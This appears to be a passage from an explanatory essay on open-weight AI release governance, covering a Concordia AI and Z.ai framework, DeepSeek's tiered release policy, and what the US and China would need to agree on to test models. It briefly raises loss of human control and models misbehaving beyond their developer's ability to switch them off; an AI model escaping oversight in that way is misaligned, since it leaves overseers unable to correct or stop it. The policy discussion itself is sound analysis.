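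Resilience is harder to account for because it varies between societies. A model that is good at hacking might be tolerable in a country where hospitals install software fixes within days, but not in one where they take months. The framework refers to "the receiving society", but a developer that publishes weights can't choose which societies receive them. The cautious approach would be to judge a release by the less resilient countries it could seriously harm, which would make the threshold much stricter.

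Concordia AI and Z.ai also leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model to do harm. They don't include loss of human control among the risks that openness increases, because they see no substantial evidence for this, but they promise to add it if better evidence appears. Leaving it out seems too generous to open weights, since a company can switch off a misbehaving model on its own servers but not on someone else's.

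Z.ai helped write the framework. Because it publishes leading models, it knows which checks are practical, and other developers may take its advice more seriously than a regulator's. But Z.ai has a commercial interest in being able to publish, and the framework leaves the final decision to the developer. The framework also presents Z.ai's conduct as an example to follow. It only makes recommendations and doesn't commit Z.ai to following them.

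No company has clearly adopted the framework so far. The closest match is DeepSeek's policy of December 3, which compares each new model with the strongest open-weight one. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that at the strictest of the policy's three levels, DeepSeek won't publish the weights without a documented safety margin between the model and the company's red lines.

DeepSeek also says it won't release a model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. Like the framework, its policy uses red lines and treats stronger models more strictly, and Concordia AI had recently assessed one of DeepSeek's models. But similar rules can develop separately, and DeepSeek's differ in some ways, such as covering loss of control and relying more on a moving baseline.

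### What the United States and China would have to agree on

None of the five candidates can stop both American and Chinese companies from publishing model weights. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers probably wouldn't prevent malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. Restricting only Chinese developers would have the same problem, though to a lesser extent while most of the strongest open models are Chinese.

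The two governments would probably have to start with a narrow danger that worries both. Amodei suggests biological weapons, because preventing AI from helping to make them is in China's interest too. MacCarthy is more hopeful and includes cyberattacks and loss of control. He notes that the two countries' police already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. Cyberattacks may be harder to agree on than biological weapons, since both governments have uses for them.

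They would then need to test open and closed models alike, so the United States would have to drop its exclusion. MacCarthy would go further and make safety tests a condition for selling or offering any model in the American market. He thinks this would give Washington something to bargain with. It would matter most to Chinese companies that earn money from American customers.

Each side would also have to trust the other's results. Neither is likely to hand its best unreleased models to a rival government, and the American hacking tests are classified. Each country could instead test its own companies' models by an agreed method and share the results. Cheating would be easier to detect with open weights than with closed models, because the other country could download the model and repeat the test. Detecting it wouldn't undo the release, but a government caught approving a dangerous model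 would find it harder to get concessions later.

Both governments would also need the power to stop a release after a failed test. By its own terms, Trump's order can't be used as a basis for mandatory approval, and China's framework isn't binding. An agreement would therefore need new rules in both countries, or at least enough pressure on companies to have the same effect. Other countries with capable developers, such as France, would eventually have to join, because a company could otherwise release its model weights from there.

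The dispute over chips could hinder an agreement between the United States and China on testing models. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China and to act against smuggling. TC260 lists export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software among the risks to AI security. If China demanded more chips in return for testing its models, the United States would have to choose between slowing its rival and making releases safer. The two governments may do better to negotiate about testing and chips separately.

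Trump and Xi Jinping met in the United States in late September 2026 and were expected to discuss AI safety, according to Hall. It is unclear whether they agreed on anything about open weights, but companies still appear to make their own release decisions. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November after choosing its own safety measures, and DeepSeek's December policy leaves its releases to a committee of its own staff.
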